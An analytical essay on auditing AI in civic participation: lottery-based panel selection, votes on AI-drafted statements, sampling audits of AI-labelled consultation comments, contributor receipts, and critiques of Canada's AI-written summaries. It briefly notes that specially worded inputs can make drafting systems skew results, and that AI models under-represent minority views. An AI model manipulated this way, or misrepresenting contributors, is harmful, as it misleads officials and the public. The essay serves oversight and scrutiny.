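Organizers of citizens' assemblies have found a way to limit an algorithm's power over a decision without checking how it works. These assemblies are groups of randomly selected residents who discuss a policy and make recommendations. Organizers invite thousands of people, then choose from the volunteers a panel that meets quotas for characteristics such as age and gender. Because some groups volunteer more than others, organizers use software to find panels that meet all the quotas while giving each volunteer as equal a chance as possible of being chosen. According to People Powered's *Panelot random selection algorithm*, one such program has helped select more than 40 assemblies.

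In *Fair Sortition Made Transparent*, Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia point out that if the software also makes the final choice, observers cannot verify that a particular volunteer had any chance of being chosen. They propose that the software prepare 1,000 panels that all meet the quotas. Organizers number the panels from 000 to 999 and publish an anonymized list of who is on each one. Lottery machines then pick a panel by drawing three balls in public, one for each digit. Anyone can work out a volunteer's chance by counting the panels that include them. Someone on 150 panels has a 15% chance.

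Organizers in Michigan tried a lottery like this in 2020. Flanigan and colleagues tested the idea on data from 11 real selections and found that it barely reduced fairness to volunteers. With their best method, limiting the choice to 1,000 panels lowered the smallest chance of selection among volunteers by at most 0.21 percentage points.

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, also used a public draw for its first citizens' assembly, on food policy. According to *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023), its president, Bärbel Bas, held the draw on 21 July 2023, after inviting 19,327 randomly selected residents. The Bundestag's *Random sampling* explains that an algorithm had put together several possible assemblies, and the draw decided which 160 people would take part.

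A public draw prevents organizers from choosing the winning panel, but they could still fill the list with panels that suit them. If one person appears on 950 of the 1,000 panels, she may be one of the few volunteers who can fill a quota, or the organizers may want her there. Flanigan and colleagues acknowledge that observers cannot tell which is true without verifying the underlying software.

De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, offer a selection method that is easier to explain. It gives every panel that meets the quotas an equal chance of being chosen. Organizers could do this by drawing random panels from the volunteers until one met every quota, but that would take far too long, so de Azevedo and Gölz use a complicated algorithm that has the same effect. The public can understand what the algorithm should do, but an ordinary observer still cannot check that it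 did so.

The draw also doesn't test whether the organizers chose sensible quotas. In *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues asked people in the UK which of two imaginary assembly members would represent them better. Respondents gave more weight to political alignment than to any demographic characteristic. The researchers then simulated panels drawn from 1,151 respondents. Even with quotas for both demographics and party, the panels matched the whole group's level of concern about climate change no better than panels picked at random. An honest lottery could therefore produce a climate assembly that meets every quota but doesn't represent the public's level of concern about climate change.

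Drawing lots works for choices with many equally acceptable answers, such as who should sit on a panel. It would make no sense for a forecast, because at most one of the conflicting answers could be right.

### Voting on a draft that an AI system wrote

Participants can also vote on a statement that an AI system has drafted. A well-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) explains that such systems draft several statements from people's written opinions, predict how each person would rate them, and use the predictions to select one. Participants can then judge the selected statement for themselves.

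When participants vote to accept a statement that an AI drafted from their comments, the vote confirms that they accepted its wording. A participant doesn't need to know how the system processed her comment, because she can compare the statement with her own opinion. If the draft claims a consensus that doesn't exist, the group can vote it down. But people have to cast real votes, because a prediction that 80% of them would approve is another AI-produced forecast.

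A vote reveals much less about drafts the participants never saw. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve a statement calling for a six-storey limit, but 75 would have preferred an eight-storey limit with some cheaper flats. A yes-or-no vote on the first statement would not reveal this. Vague drafts also win approval easily. Supporters of rural clinics and of urban hospitals could all vote for "expanding healthcare infrastructure", and the vote would hide their disagreement just as the summary did. Participants could reduce both problems by adding their own rival drafts to the vote. Even then, a majority vote would not show that a statement was fair to the minority or that its claims were true.

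Someone might also manipulate the drafting. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) uses data from a 2023 British deliberation experiment to study how specially worded contributions can make such systems amplify some views or suppress others. Participants can reject a draft that seems skewed, but they may not realize a better one was possible.

Revel and Pénigaud object more fundamentally to treating these statements as findings about what a group wants. They argue that a collective will does not exist independently of the procedure for finding it. A recount can correct an election result because the ballots determine the right total before anyone counts them, but nothing comparable determines a group's considered view. Revel and Pénigaud would use AI-drafted statements as "compasses" to help people explore possible agreement, and they warn against making the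 statements binding.

Their argument is convincing when an AI system selects a statement by predicting people's reactions, but less so when people actually vote. The result of a referendum also depends on who wrote the question and how they worded it, yet people can still accept the result as binding if they agreed to the procedure beforehand. A group could give an AI-drafted statement the same authority if everyone bound by it could vote, propose alternatives, and know before voting what approval would commit them to.

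## Could ordinary readers audit an AI's count of public opinion by sampling?

Ordinary readers could check an AI's count of comments much as auditors check an election, by classifying a few hundred randomly chosen comments themselves. This works if the readers' mistakes fall evenly on both sides. Mistakes that favour one side can lead them to confirm the wrong majority, however many comments they read.

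In an invented example, a city receives 20,000 comments on a plan, and each one either opposes or supports it. An AI system labels every comment, and software adds up the labels. The resulting AI-coded count is 11,600 opposed (58%) and 8,400 in support, a margin of 16 points.

### Running the audit

The city could run the audit in four steps:

1. The city numbers the comments and publishes written definitions of "oppose" and "support". It also publishes a hash commitment to the comments and another to the AI's labels.
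2. People from both sides of the argument roll dice in public, and software uses the digits to choose comments.
3. A lay reader, meaning someone without special training, reads each chosen comment and says which category it belongs to. She does not see the AI's label.
4. The auditors update a score after each comment. They stop when it reaches 20, which gives a 5% risk limit, or else have people read all 20,000 comments.

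In a polling-style audit, each comment a reader calls opposed multiplies the score by 1.16, and each one called supportive multiplies it by 0.84. If readers would classify 58% of all the comments as opposed, as the AI did, the audit takes about 240 comments on average. Reading those at two minutes each takes eight hours, compared with about 17 working weeks for all 20,000.

The audit could be shorter if it compared each reader's answer with the AI's label for the same comment. Under the standard comparison formula, with a 16-point margin and the same constant as for ballots (γ = 1.039, doubled in the formula to 2.078), each match multiplies the score by about 1.083, so 38 matches in a row are enough. But each comment that the AI labelled "oppose" and the reader calls supportive adds about 41 comments to the audit.

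If more than one comment in 41 (2.4%) has a label that wrongly favours the reported majority, the score shrinks faster than it grows, and the audit will probably require reading every comment. Each mistake in the other direction saves reading only about eight comments. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, the score stops growing when about 6% of all labels are wrong. Scanners rarely switch a vote, so the formula suits them, but two careful people will disagree about comments far more often than that.

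Letting readers answer "unclear" would help. If a reader answers "unclear" where the AI said "oppose", that adds about eight comments to the audit instead of 41. In the polling version, that answer leaves the score unchanged.

### Random mistakes and one-sided mistakes

If the AI labelled every comment correctly but readers misread 15% of them at random, the readers would recognize 9,860 of the 11,600 opposing comments and mistake 1,260 of the 8,400 supportive ones for opposition. They would count 11,120 opposing comments, or 55.6%, which would reduce the margin from 16 points to 11.2. The number of comments a polling-style audit needs is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so the audit would need about 485 comments, twice as many as before. If the auditors kept using multipliers based on 58%, they would need about 600.

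If readers misread 25% of the comments, the margin halves and the audit needs about 950 comments. Random errors that are equally common on both sides make the audit longer, but they cannot turn a minority into a majority or break a tie.

The standard comparison formula would fail at a 15% misreading rate, but a comparison test tuned to that rate would work with a sample of a little over 300 comments. The auditors wouldn't have to know the rate in advance if they used a method like Stark's ALPHA, which adjusts to the comments already read.

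If three people read each comment and the majority answer counted, random errors would fall from 15% to about 6%. The audit would then need only about 310 comments, but it would take 930 readings instead of 485. Drawing more comments therefore averages out random mistakes with less reading than having three people read each one.

One-sided mistakes are much more dangerous. Suppose 52% of the writers support the plan, but many of them add reservations, such as "Build it, but sort out the parking first." If readers mistake 15% of the supportive comments for opposition and never make the opposite mistake, they will find 55.8% opposed. The audit would confirm the AI's false majority after about 500 comments. Drawing 5,000 would make the readers more certain of the wrong answer, and a full reading by the same kind of reader would also give about 55.8%.

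A full hand count of ballots corrects a wrong result because the marks on the paper are usually clear. Comments can be less clear, so even a full reading can repeat the mistake the audit was supposed to catch. The 5% risk limit therefore applies to the result these readers would reach if they read every comment, which may not be what the commenters meant.

If the AI misread the same comments in the same way as the readers, comparing their answers wouldn't reveal the problem. Having two readers check each comment wouldn't help either if they shared the same bias, because they would agree. The simplest solution is to ask people to tick "support" or "oppose" when they submit their comments, so that nobody has to infer their position from the text.

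### How often do people agree about what a comment says?

The best evidence comes from Consult, a tool the UK government's Incubator for AI built to analyse public consultations. Consult suggests themes for each question, and the officials running the consultation edit and approve them. A large language model then assigns one or more of the themes to every response.

The evaluations measure agreement using F1, a score that is 1 if two sets of themes are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If Consult assigns themes A and B and a reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 0.8.

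In the largest test, 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses about reforms to disability benefits. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports that reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers working independently chose identical themes for 65%. It concludes that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with each other.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Every reviewer saw Consult's choices already ticked and decided whether to change them, spending a median of 19 seconds on each response. A hurried reviewer may leave a doubtful tick in place, which counts as agreement. The two percentages also come from different phases of the test, and officials commented on the themes between those phases.

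A smaller test in the same evaluation suggests how much the procedure matters. Consult also sorted replies sent through a campaign website. When two people reviewed each reply, Consult's F1 score was about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, and the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per reply, Consult scored about 0.86. The list of themes may have improved between the phases, or the single reviewers may have accepted more of Consult's choices.

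The UK Department for Transport built a tool with the Alan Turing Institute to label consultation responses. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 against people who coded the responses without seeing the tool's labels, and 0.93 against people who started from its labels and corrected them. The two tests used different consultations, so seeing the labels may explain only part of the gap, but the department acknowledges that it can influence reviewers. A lay audit should therefore hide the AI's labels from its readers, even though this makes the AI look worse.

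| Test | AI compared with people | People compared with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | – |
| Consult, call for views on the water industry | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Consult, disability benefits | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Transport tool, coders did not see its labels | 0.75 | – |
| Transport tool, reviewers corrected its labels | 0.93 | – |

*F1 scores for assigning themes to responses.*

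The Scottish figure comes from *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* by French, Ryall and colleagues (2026), who also found that Consult and expert reviewers ranked the themes almost identically. The water figures come from a government announcement, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*.

Lay readers may agree less often than these reviewers did. The Department for Transport cites a 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues that measured how often two people gave the same label to a text. Online crowd workers agreed about 56% of the time, and trained research assistants about 79%. ChatGPT gave the same label on repeated attempts about 97% of the time, but an AI can be consistently wrong.

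If two people each misread 15% of comments at random when choosing between "oppose" and "support", they will agree about 75% of the time. The study's tasks differed from this one, so its figures don't convert directly into misreading rates, but 15% does not seem too high an estimate for untrained readers. The city could measure agreement on a trial batch before deciding how many readers to recruit.

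These evaluations also show signs of one-sided disagreement. Reviewers of the disability consultation added 19,047 theme labels and removed only 6,498, so Consult assigned fewer themes than they wanted. The transport tool, by contrast, assigned more themes than coders who worked without seeing its labels. It found 90% of the themes they assigned, but only 71% of its labels matched theirs.

Such differences can change the percentages without changing the ranking. In the disability consultation, the reviewers' corrections moved the common themes by half a place on average, and only four of 140 themes moved by more than two places. The claim that "cost was the most common concern" is therefore more reliable than the claim that 58% of respondents raised it.

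None of these scores directly tests a count of supporters and opponents. DSIT's *Consult*, the UK science and technology department's description of the tool, says that the tool first sorts free-text responses by agreement or disagreement and later rewrites the topics in neutral terms. A neutral theme such as "parking" can include both supporters and opponents. The evaluation of the disability consultation scored only the themes. Some users of the transport tool noticed that it had misread the sentiment of a response, and mistakes of that kind could change a majority.

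Good results on earlier consultations cannot replace an audit of the current one, because accuracy varies by question. When coders worked without seeing the transport tool's labels, its F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. The department makes checking individual labels optional and prefers to have people review the list of themes and read responses for the final report. That is reasonable if the report describes only broad patterns, but the city in the example has announced a majority, which depends on how individual responses were labelled.

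The transport tool shows its users a 95% confidence interval for each theme's share, which estimates how much the share might vary if other, similar people had replied. The software calculates the interval by repeatedly resampling the labelled responses as if every label were correct. If the AI mislabelled 1,000 comments, the interval would not account for those errors.

### What the public wants from Consult

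The British innovation foundation Nesta ran 18 small-group sessions with 144 members of the public in May and June 2025. *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* reports that 60% felt positive about public services using the AI tool Consult and 18% felt negative. Only 42% were comfortable with the level of risk, while 34% were not.

Participants chose up to three safeguards that mattered most to them, and 85% included human oversight. Participants thought the share of responses that people check should depend on the topic, with more checking for sensitive and local issues. One said it should depend on "the weightiness of the decision".

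The sample size in an election-style audit depends mainly on the margin, so an important decision with a large margin would get little checking. The city could meet the participants' request by choosing a stricter risk limit for important decisions. With a limit of 1% instead of 5%, the audit in the example would need about 365 comments instead of 240. For local issues, the city could also recruit readers who know the area, since a larger sample doesn't help readers who can't understand a local reference.

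Participants doubted that AI could understand slang, sarcasm and emotional language. Even after hearing how the developers planned to address the risk, more than three quarters still worried that someone might manipulate the model. Nesta also advised organizations to record how they decide on themes, and an outsider would need that record to question the categories.

The participants wanted staff to keep the skills needed for effective oversight, and one asked for "someone who has a lot of experience". They did not specifically ask for lay readers. Nesta worked with the tool's developers, who supplied information for the videos shown to participants and reviewed the scripts, so the participants may have seen a more favourable account than a critic would have given.

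### Using readers to correct the count

The city could use the readers' answers to correct the AI's percentage, not only to confirm or reject the majority. Prediction-powered inference, a method statisticians published in 2023, uses a small human-labelled sample to correct an estimate based on many AI labels (explained in Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*).

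Suppose readers classify 400 randomly drawn comments. They change 28 of the AI's labels from "oppose" to "support" and 16 from "support" to "oppose". On balance, the AI counted 12 too many opponents, or three percentage points. Subtracting this from the AI's 58% gives 55% opposed, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.2 points. If the city used only the readers' 400 answers, the margin of error would be about 4.9 points, and readers would have to classify about 900 comments to match the combined method.

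The method requires less reading because the AI's labels account for most of the variation between comments, and the readers only have to estimate the net error. A comparison audit has the same advantage. But in the simplest version of the method, the city must fix the sample size in advance, and the result is an estimate with no rule for what to do next. The city would still have to promise a full reading if the range included 50%. Like the audit, the method treats the readers' answers as correct, so it would not remove a bias the readers share.

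In an October 2026 study, Choi and colleagues examine how to measure an AI's accuracy when people can check only some of its answers. One option is direct auditing, in which people check a random sample. The auditors can first group the answers by the AI's stated confidence, then sample from every group in proportion to its size. This works even if the AI is badly overconfident, because the auditors use its confidence only to form the groups.

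The researchers simulated such audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test, 80.5% of which were correct. With 200 checked answers, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.8 points for a simple random sample of the same size, so grouping the answers saved roughly a fifth of the checking. But checking the same number of answers from every group raised the typical error to 4.56 points, because it used too many checks on small groups.

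The savings might disappear with comments. The Department for Transport found that its model assigned theme labels with near certainty every time, even when reviewers thought it was wrong. Confidence would vary too little to be much use for grouping the comments.

The other option is to have a second AI judge the first one's answers. People still have to check a sample, to find out how often the judge accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. Suppose the first AI labels 85% of the comments correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of the correct labels and 40% of the wrong ones. It will accept 86.75% of all the labels. Auditors who know the two acceptance rates can recover the true accuracy:

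(0.8675 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) = 0.85.

But estimating the two rates also takes human work. With these figures, the auditors would need about 1.7 times as many human-checked comments as they would to audit the first AI directly, even if the judge cost nothing to run.

Choi and colleagues found that this is the usual result. They tested 56 pairings of a model with a judge on each of two benchmarks. The judge reduced the number of human checks in only six pairings on the first benchmark and in none on the second. In one case, the judge was right 84% of the time, yet using it would have required four times as many human checks. The best pairing used GPT-5.5 to judge Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. Even for the pairings that saved checks, they assumed that auditors can easily obtain enough correct and incorrect answers to test the judge.

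The study used multiple-choice questions with known answers, and it does not fully account for human mistakes or open-ended tasks. Comments would probably be harder than these questions. The study also measures overall accuracy, which may not be enough to show which side has the majority. In the city's count, 1,600 labels would have to be wrong in the same direction to erase the lead, so accuracy above 92% would prove that the reported majority is correct. At 85% accuracy, it could be correct or incorrect, depending on how many of the mistakes favor each side.

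### Reading what the software discarded

Lawyers have a related way to check software that sorts text. In American lawsuits, each side may have to give the other its relevant documents, and a large company can have millions to search. Software sorts them by relevance, and lawyers read a random sample of the ones it marked irrelevant. They call this an elusion test because they are looking for relevant documents that eluded the search.

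Suppose the software discards 900,000 documents and the lawyers find nothing relevant in a random sample of 300. They can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the discarded documents are relevant. But that still leaves room for up to about 9,000 relevant documents, and one of those could decide the case.

The two sides in a lawsuit can agree on the sample size and what counts as "relevant" before the search. The company's lawyers usually do the reading, but the opponents may negotiate to see the sampled documents and can ask the judge to order a further search. The opponents have a strong reason to look for mistakes, and the judge can settle disputes. A typical public consultation has nobody in either role.

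Cities could use the same test on comments that an AI leaves out of its count. The transport tool, for example, can flag responses as irrelevant or incoherent. Suppose the city in the example had received 24,000 comments, and its AI had discarded 4,000 as irrelevant. If all 4,000 supported the plan, supporters would lead by 12,400 to 11,600. Reading even 50 of the discarded comments would reveal the problem, but auditing the remaining 20,000 would not.

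Readers could also look for missing themes by sampling the comments that the AI left without a theme. In the disability consultation, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "none of the above", meaning they made a substantive point that the list of themes did not cover. The Incubator for AI takes this as reassurance that Consult missed no common themes. The figure is less reassuring about rare concerns, because 4.5% of 20,000 comments is 900.

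### Who chooses the categories and the readers?

In Consult, the policy team running the consultation decides which themes to use. Users of the transport tool can remove themes they consider unimportant for policy. These officials know the subject, but they may have written the plan people are commenting on. If they put "build it elsewhere" under "support in principle", every reader could apply that rule correctly and the audit would still confirm a misleading total.

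Groups for and against the plan could agree on the definitions instead. They could test the definitions on about 100 comments, which the auditors would then exclude from the draw, and publish the final wording before the AI counts anything. If they cannot agree on how to classify conditional support, the city could report it as a separate category.

To guard against one-sided mistakes, the city could pair a reader nominated by supporters with one nominated by opponents, and have them classify each comment separately. If both classify a comment as opposed, the label is unlikely to reflect a bias towards either side. Choosing readers by lottery would prevent officials from picking sympathetic ones, but it is a weaker defence against one-sided mistakes because randomly chosen residents may still share a misunderstanding.

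The auditors could then count every disputed comment against the reported majority, as election auditors do with missing ballots. If the pairs dispute 10% of the comments on each side, the 58% falls to 52.2%, and the audit needs a sample of about 3,100 comments. If they dispute more than about 14%, no sample can confirm a majority, and the city would have to acknowledge that the outcome depends on how people interpret the disputed comments.

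This rule gives the losing side a reason to dispute everything. A third reader, chosen by lottery, could settle disagreements, but this brings back some of the risk that readers share a misunderstanding. The city could publish the disputed comments, with personal details removed, so others can judge whether the objections were reasonable.

### Why an accurate count is not a measure of public opinion

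Even a perfect count describes only the people who chose to comment. Suppose opponents of the plan are twice as likely to comment as supporters. If 41% of residents oppose it, about 58% of the comments will too. Reading more comments cannot correct this, because none of them come from the residents who stayed silent.

The Department for Transport also says of its own tool that the share of responses mentioning a theme is not the share of the public who hold that view. Its guidance encourages officials to write "a dominant view was" instead of "47% of respondents felt". An audit might make this confusion worse if the public takes a confirmed 58% for the result of a referendum.

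Some comments may not come from residents. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* lists, among the uses of moderation software, preventing people from submitting AI-generated contributions to alter a consultation's result. An audit would not expose these contributions, just as it would not expose a campaign group's form letters.

A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen residents would be accurate to within about three percentage points if they all replied. The comments are more useful for finding reasons and facts that officials missed. A comment pointing out that the new buildings would block a fire route is useful even if the other 19,999 never mention it.

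## Could contributors get receipts for what an AI did with their words?

A city could give everyone who comments on a plan a receipt much like a voter's. A contributor could use it to check that her comment is in the published set and that the AI system interpreted it correctly. Anyone could then check whether the conclusion follows from the set. The first check is easy, and the second is easier than in an election because most comments don't have to be secret. The third works if the conclusion is a count, but there is no formula for summarizing 10,000 comments in a few paragraphs.

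### Finding your comment on the list

Suppose Ann submits a comment. Her device hashes the text together with a random number, and the city digitally signs the hash and returns it as her receipt. When the consultation closes, the city publishes all the hashes, along with the comments that can be public. It also posts a hash commitment to the whole list before the AI system reads anything. Ann then looks for her hash. If it is missing, her signed receipt proves that the city received it, and she can reveal her text and random number to show what the city left out.

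The random number prevents clash attacks. Consultations are especially vulnerable to these attacks because campaign groups ask supporters to send identical letters. If 3,000 people sent the same text and the hash depended only on the text, the city could list the letter once and all 3,000 would find "their" entry.

As with voting receipts, a few checkers can be enough to reveal a problem. If staff lose 50 comments at random and 5% of contributors check their receipts, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them finds their comment missing.

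Decidim, an open-source participation platform first developed for Barcelona, offers a partial receipt. It displays a fingerprint (a hash) of each proposal, which anyone can recompute from the text. But the website calculates the fingerprint from the current text, so if someone alters a proposal, the new fingerprint will match the new text. Only a person who saved the old fingerprint can prove the change. The fingerprint also doesn't show whether an AI system analysed the proposal.

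Canada's innovation ministry used AI to analyse a public consultation on its national AI strategy in October 2025. When Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, wrote about the resulting report in February, the government had posted its expert advisers' reports but not the public's answers. By April, researchers could download the answers. A contributor could then look for her own, but without an earlier hash commitment, nobody outside the government could tell whether the released file was the one the AI had processed.

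### Checking what the AI understood

The city could also show Ann how the AI labelled her comment, for example "opposes the plan, worried about parking". If she objects, other people can read her public comment and help settle the dispute. They couldn't do this for a voter who says a machine recorded the wrong name, because nobody else saw which name the voter touched on the screen. If Ann wrote "Great, another tower nobody asked for" and the AI recorded support, most readers would see the mistake.

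Some comments remain ambiguous. A resident who wrote "Fine, but only with more buses" might decide, after seeing a close result, that she had meant to oppose the plan. The city should therefore collect corrections before it publishes any totals, and keep the original text beside each correction.

Corrections can also make an accurate total less accurate. Suppose 5,000 comments support the plan and 5,000 oppose it, and the AI mislabels 400 on each side. The errors cancel out, so it still reports 5,000 each. Opponents then organize a drive to check labels and correct 300 of their 400 mislabelled comments, while supporters correct only 50 of theirs. The city now counts 5,250 opponents and 4,750 supporters, even though every correction was right. A random sample avoids this problem because which labels get checked doesn't depend on who responds to a campaign. The city could still correct individual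 records, but it should use a random sample to test whether the reported majority is right.

Few organizers seem to have tried anything like this. In *Using AI after a participatory process finishes*, People Powered lists "contribution tracking", which would show participants how their own contributions appeared in the results, among ideas it has not yet seen enough examples of.

### Fake contributors and private ones

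A complete list of comments doesn't show that a different person wrote each one. Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they recruited residents of Ann Arbor and Seattle for the paid study reported in *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government*. Some people who joined the video sessions had received the link from associates and admitted that they did not live in the United States. The researchers then compared addresses, browser time zones and internet connections, and removed people only when several signs suggested they were ineligible. They also insisted on delivering payment physically, so that people abroad could not collect it.

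A city could post a one-time code to every registered address and report the comments that came with a code separately. It should still read the others, since people who work in the city or have no fixed address may have useful things to say. Codes would limit how many comments one person could send, but they wouldn't show whether a resident wrote her comment herself or copied it from a campaign.

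The Consultation Institute, which advises on public consultations, warns of synthetic campaigns that imitate genuine contributors. Software can remove letters with nearly identical wording, but a campaign could use an AI to word each letter differently. Receipts would not help, because every fake contributor could get a valid one.

Other contributors are genuine but need secrecy. A nurse who reports dangerous understaffing may fear her employer. The city could list the hash of her comment without the text, so that only she could confirm it was included, but outsiders could not then judge how the AI had labelled it. The best substitute for public checking is probably a small panel drawn from opposing sides that reads the private comments in confidence and checks a sample of the labels, though everyone else would have to rely on the panel.

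Often only part of a comment needs to be private. The city could hash each sentence separately, with its own random number, and publish the public sentences alongside only the hashes of the private ones. Readers would see where sentences had been withheld, and the nurse could confirm that nobody had changed the rest.

Her receipt, text and random number together let her prove exactly what she wrote, so her employer could demand that proof. A voter's receipt is designed to avoid this risk. For sensitive subjects, the city should let people comment anonymously and decline a receipt, even though they would then be unable to prove that their comment had disappeared.

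### Why a summary is harder to check than a total

If the city publishes the AI's labels, anyone can add them up. The city could instead publish a sentence, such as "Residents accept taller buildings but worry about parking," and link it to supporting comments that readers can open. MIT Media Lab describes a system that traces each of its conclusions to the words of specific people in this way.

Such links can expose an invented claim, but not an omission. A summary might cite 40 real comments about parking and leave out 900 about rents, and every link would still work. To find the gap, someone has to start from each comment and look for a sentence in the summary that reflects it. Ann can do this for her own comment, but she and the city may disagree about whether "concerns about affordability" covers what she wrote about her landlord.

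### Did Canada's summaries leave people out?

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, tried to measure this for every contributor in two parts of the Canadian consultation. In all, 11,383 people had given more than 64,600 answers to 26 questions. The ministry sorted the answers with several large language models, and people reviewed the work at several stages. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, the ministry said that its reviewers had ensured "comprehensive representation of all perspectives", and that some of the report's text came directly from the AI system. Readers had little in the report to check the claim of comprehensive representation against. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the report attributed strong views to respondents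 without making clear which respondents, or how many, held them.

Mahajan examined the official summaries on education and on trust in AI, each six sentences long. He used an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A contributor's coverage score is the similarity between her submission and the closest summary sentence. Coverage averaged 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust in AI.

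For comparison, in the April 2026 version, Mahajan drew six submissions at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage. He repeated this 2,000 times. The random draws averaged 0.565 and 0.579, so he concluded that the official summaries represented people 9.1% and 8.0% worse than randomly chosen submissions would have.

But a submission could combine answers to three questions and cover far more subjects than one sentence of a summary. It was also written in the same everyday language as the other submissions. The April version doesn't describe any step to shorten the random texts to the length of the summaries.

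A later abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, an online collection of work on innovation in governance, compares the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length. This time the summaries had higher average coverage, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The headline finding reversed because Mahajan changed the baseline. The abstract also describes 5,253 records from 2,861 participants, where the April version had reported 5,253 respondents. According to the April version, 2,392 people answered on both topics, so it had counted them twice.

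Anyone with a calculator could have questioned other claims in the April version:

- It called 16.9% and 15.3% of participants "effectively excluded". But it counted someone as excluded if her score was more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped set of scores, about 16% fall below that line, however good the summary is.
- It reported that fewer than one random draw in 1,000 would score as low as the official summaries. Yet the summaries were only about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average. If the random scores were roughly bell-shaped, about one draw in 60 would be that low.
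- It found that only 13% and 18% of participants' key phrases appeared in the summaries, which it called "inconsistent with good-faith compression". The software had extracted over 2,200 phrases from each set of submissions and 30 from each summary. Any six-sentence summary would miss most of them.

Mahajan's stronger evidence is that low scores were concentrated among critics of technology. On the trust topic, 88% of the 193 submissions in a group that distrusted technology and its oversight fell below the line. So did 79% of the 173 submissions criticizing educational technology, but none of the 335 about workforce skills. The later abstract still reports this pattern. It also reports that quotations chosen from the submissions gave better coverage than the official summaries in no more words. Mahajan tested the quotations on submissions he had not used to choose them, so the improvement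 did not come only from fitting them to particular people.

Even this doesn't prove that the summaries ignored the critics. The official summary on trust includes a sentence about strong scepticism and strict regulation. Mahajan acknowledges that his score cannot distinguish an omission from a fair generalization, such as turning "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". His audit also left out 154 submissions written in French, an official language of Canada, and another 182 shorter than five words. Still, the pattern is a good reason to reread the critics' submissions and compare them with the summaries.

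It is much weaker evidence about any one person. Mahajan's software can create pages where contributors check whether a summary represents them, which is perhaps the closest thing yet to a receipt for this link. But when he tried two other embedding models, between 9% and 14% of contributors switched between included and excluded. If each model excludes 16% of people, the other model would include between 28% and 43% of those the first excluded, so a page telling Ann that the summary had excluded her could easily be wrong.

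Others could question Mahajan's results because he described his method in detail and used public data. An AI-written summary and any audit of it both need that openness. The auditor should also choose the baseline before seeing any scores, for the same reason a city should define "support" before it counts comments.

### Asking people whether a summary represents them

Organizers can ask people how well a summary represents their views instead of measuring the distance between texts. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five AI models wrote 750 summaries of different subsets. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and rated how well a summary represented it, from 1 to 5. Their own opinions were not among those summarized, so they were judging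 whether the summary reflected a view like theirs.

The researchers gave the same opinions and summaries to AI judges and compared their ratings with people's. The correlation never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A judge that the researchers trained on people's ratings reached about 0.48. They used it to test 18 AI models and found that the models' summaries tended to under-represent minority views.

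That finding fits the pattern in Canada, but it relies on an automated judge that agrees only moderately with people. Some of the disagreement may arise because two residents with the same opinion might rate the same summary differently. Only one person rated each pairing of an opinion and a summary in the study, so we can't tell how often this happens. Still, the weak correlations are a good reason not to let one AI certify that another's summary is representative.

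A city could send the draft summary to 200 randomly chosen contributors and ask whether it reflects what they wrote. If all 200 reply and 30 say no, then about 15% of all contributors would probably object, give or take five points. Some might object only because they dislike the majority's view, so the city should ask each objector what the summary left out. Readers can then search the comments for these points and count how often each one appears.

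### Would anyone open the sources?

Yan and colleagues tested VoicesView, a tool that lets residents search what people have said at city council meetings. For each topic, it finds ten public comments and uses an AI model to summarize them. Every claim in the summary links to the transcript of a supporting comment, with the video cued to the moment the person spoke. Twenty-four residents of Ann Arbor and 48 of Seattle tried it in the autumn of 2026.

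They spent a median of about seven minutes actively using the tool. Between 53% and 75% of them opened each of the four suggested topics. The software logged their clicks on citations, but a click doesn't show that a person compared the comment with the claim. Seven minutes is also not long enough for much comparison, since comments in Ann Arbor averaged 330 words and reading the ten behind a single summary would take about 14 minutes at an ordinary pace.

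The study also didn't test whether participants could catch a false claim. Participants explored the tool freely, and researchers measured their attitudes before and afterwards. The share who felt that local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46%, although they had learned nothing about whether officials listened to them. The study had no comparison group, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase. Some participants wanted evidence. When asked what a future tool should offer, 15 of the 72 mentioned accurate or well-sourced information and 14 mentioned the council's decisions.

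The links in VoicesView cannot show which comments the search missed. VoicesView searches 647 comments in Ann Arbor and 1,292 in Seattle, but summarizes only ten at a time. In a separate test of the search method, Yan and colleagues had language models estimate the share of comments on a given topic. Even when the prompt contained the right answer, the estimates were off by an average of seven percentage points. On contested topics such as policing, one model sometimes rejected the figure it was given and produced a different one.

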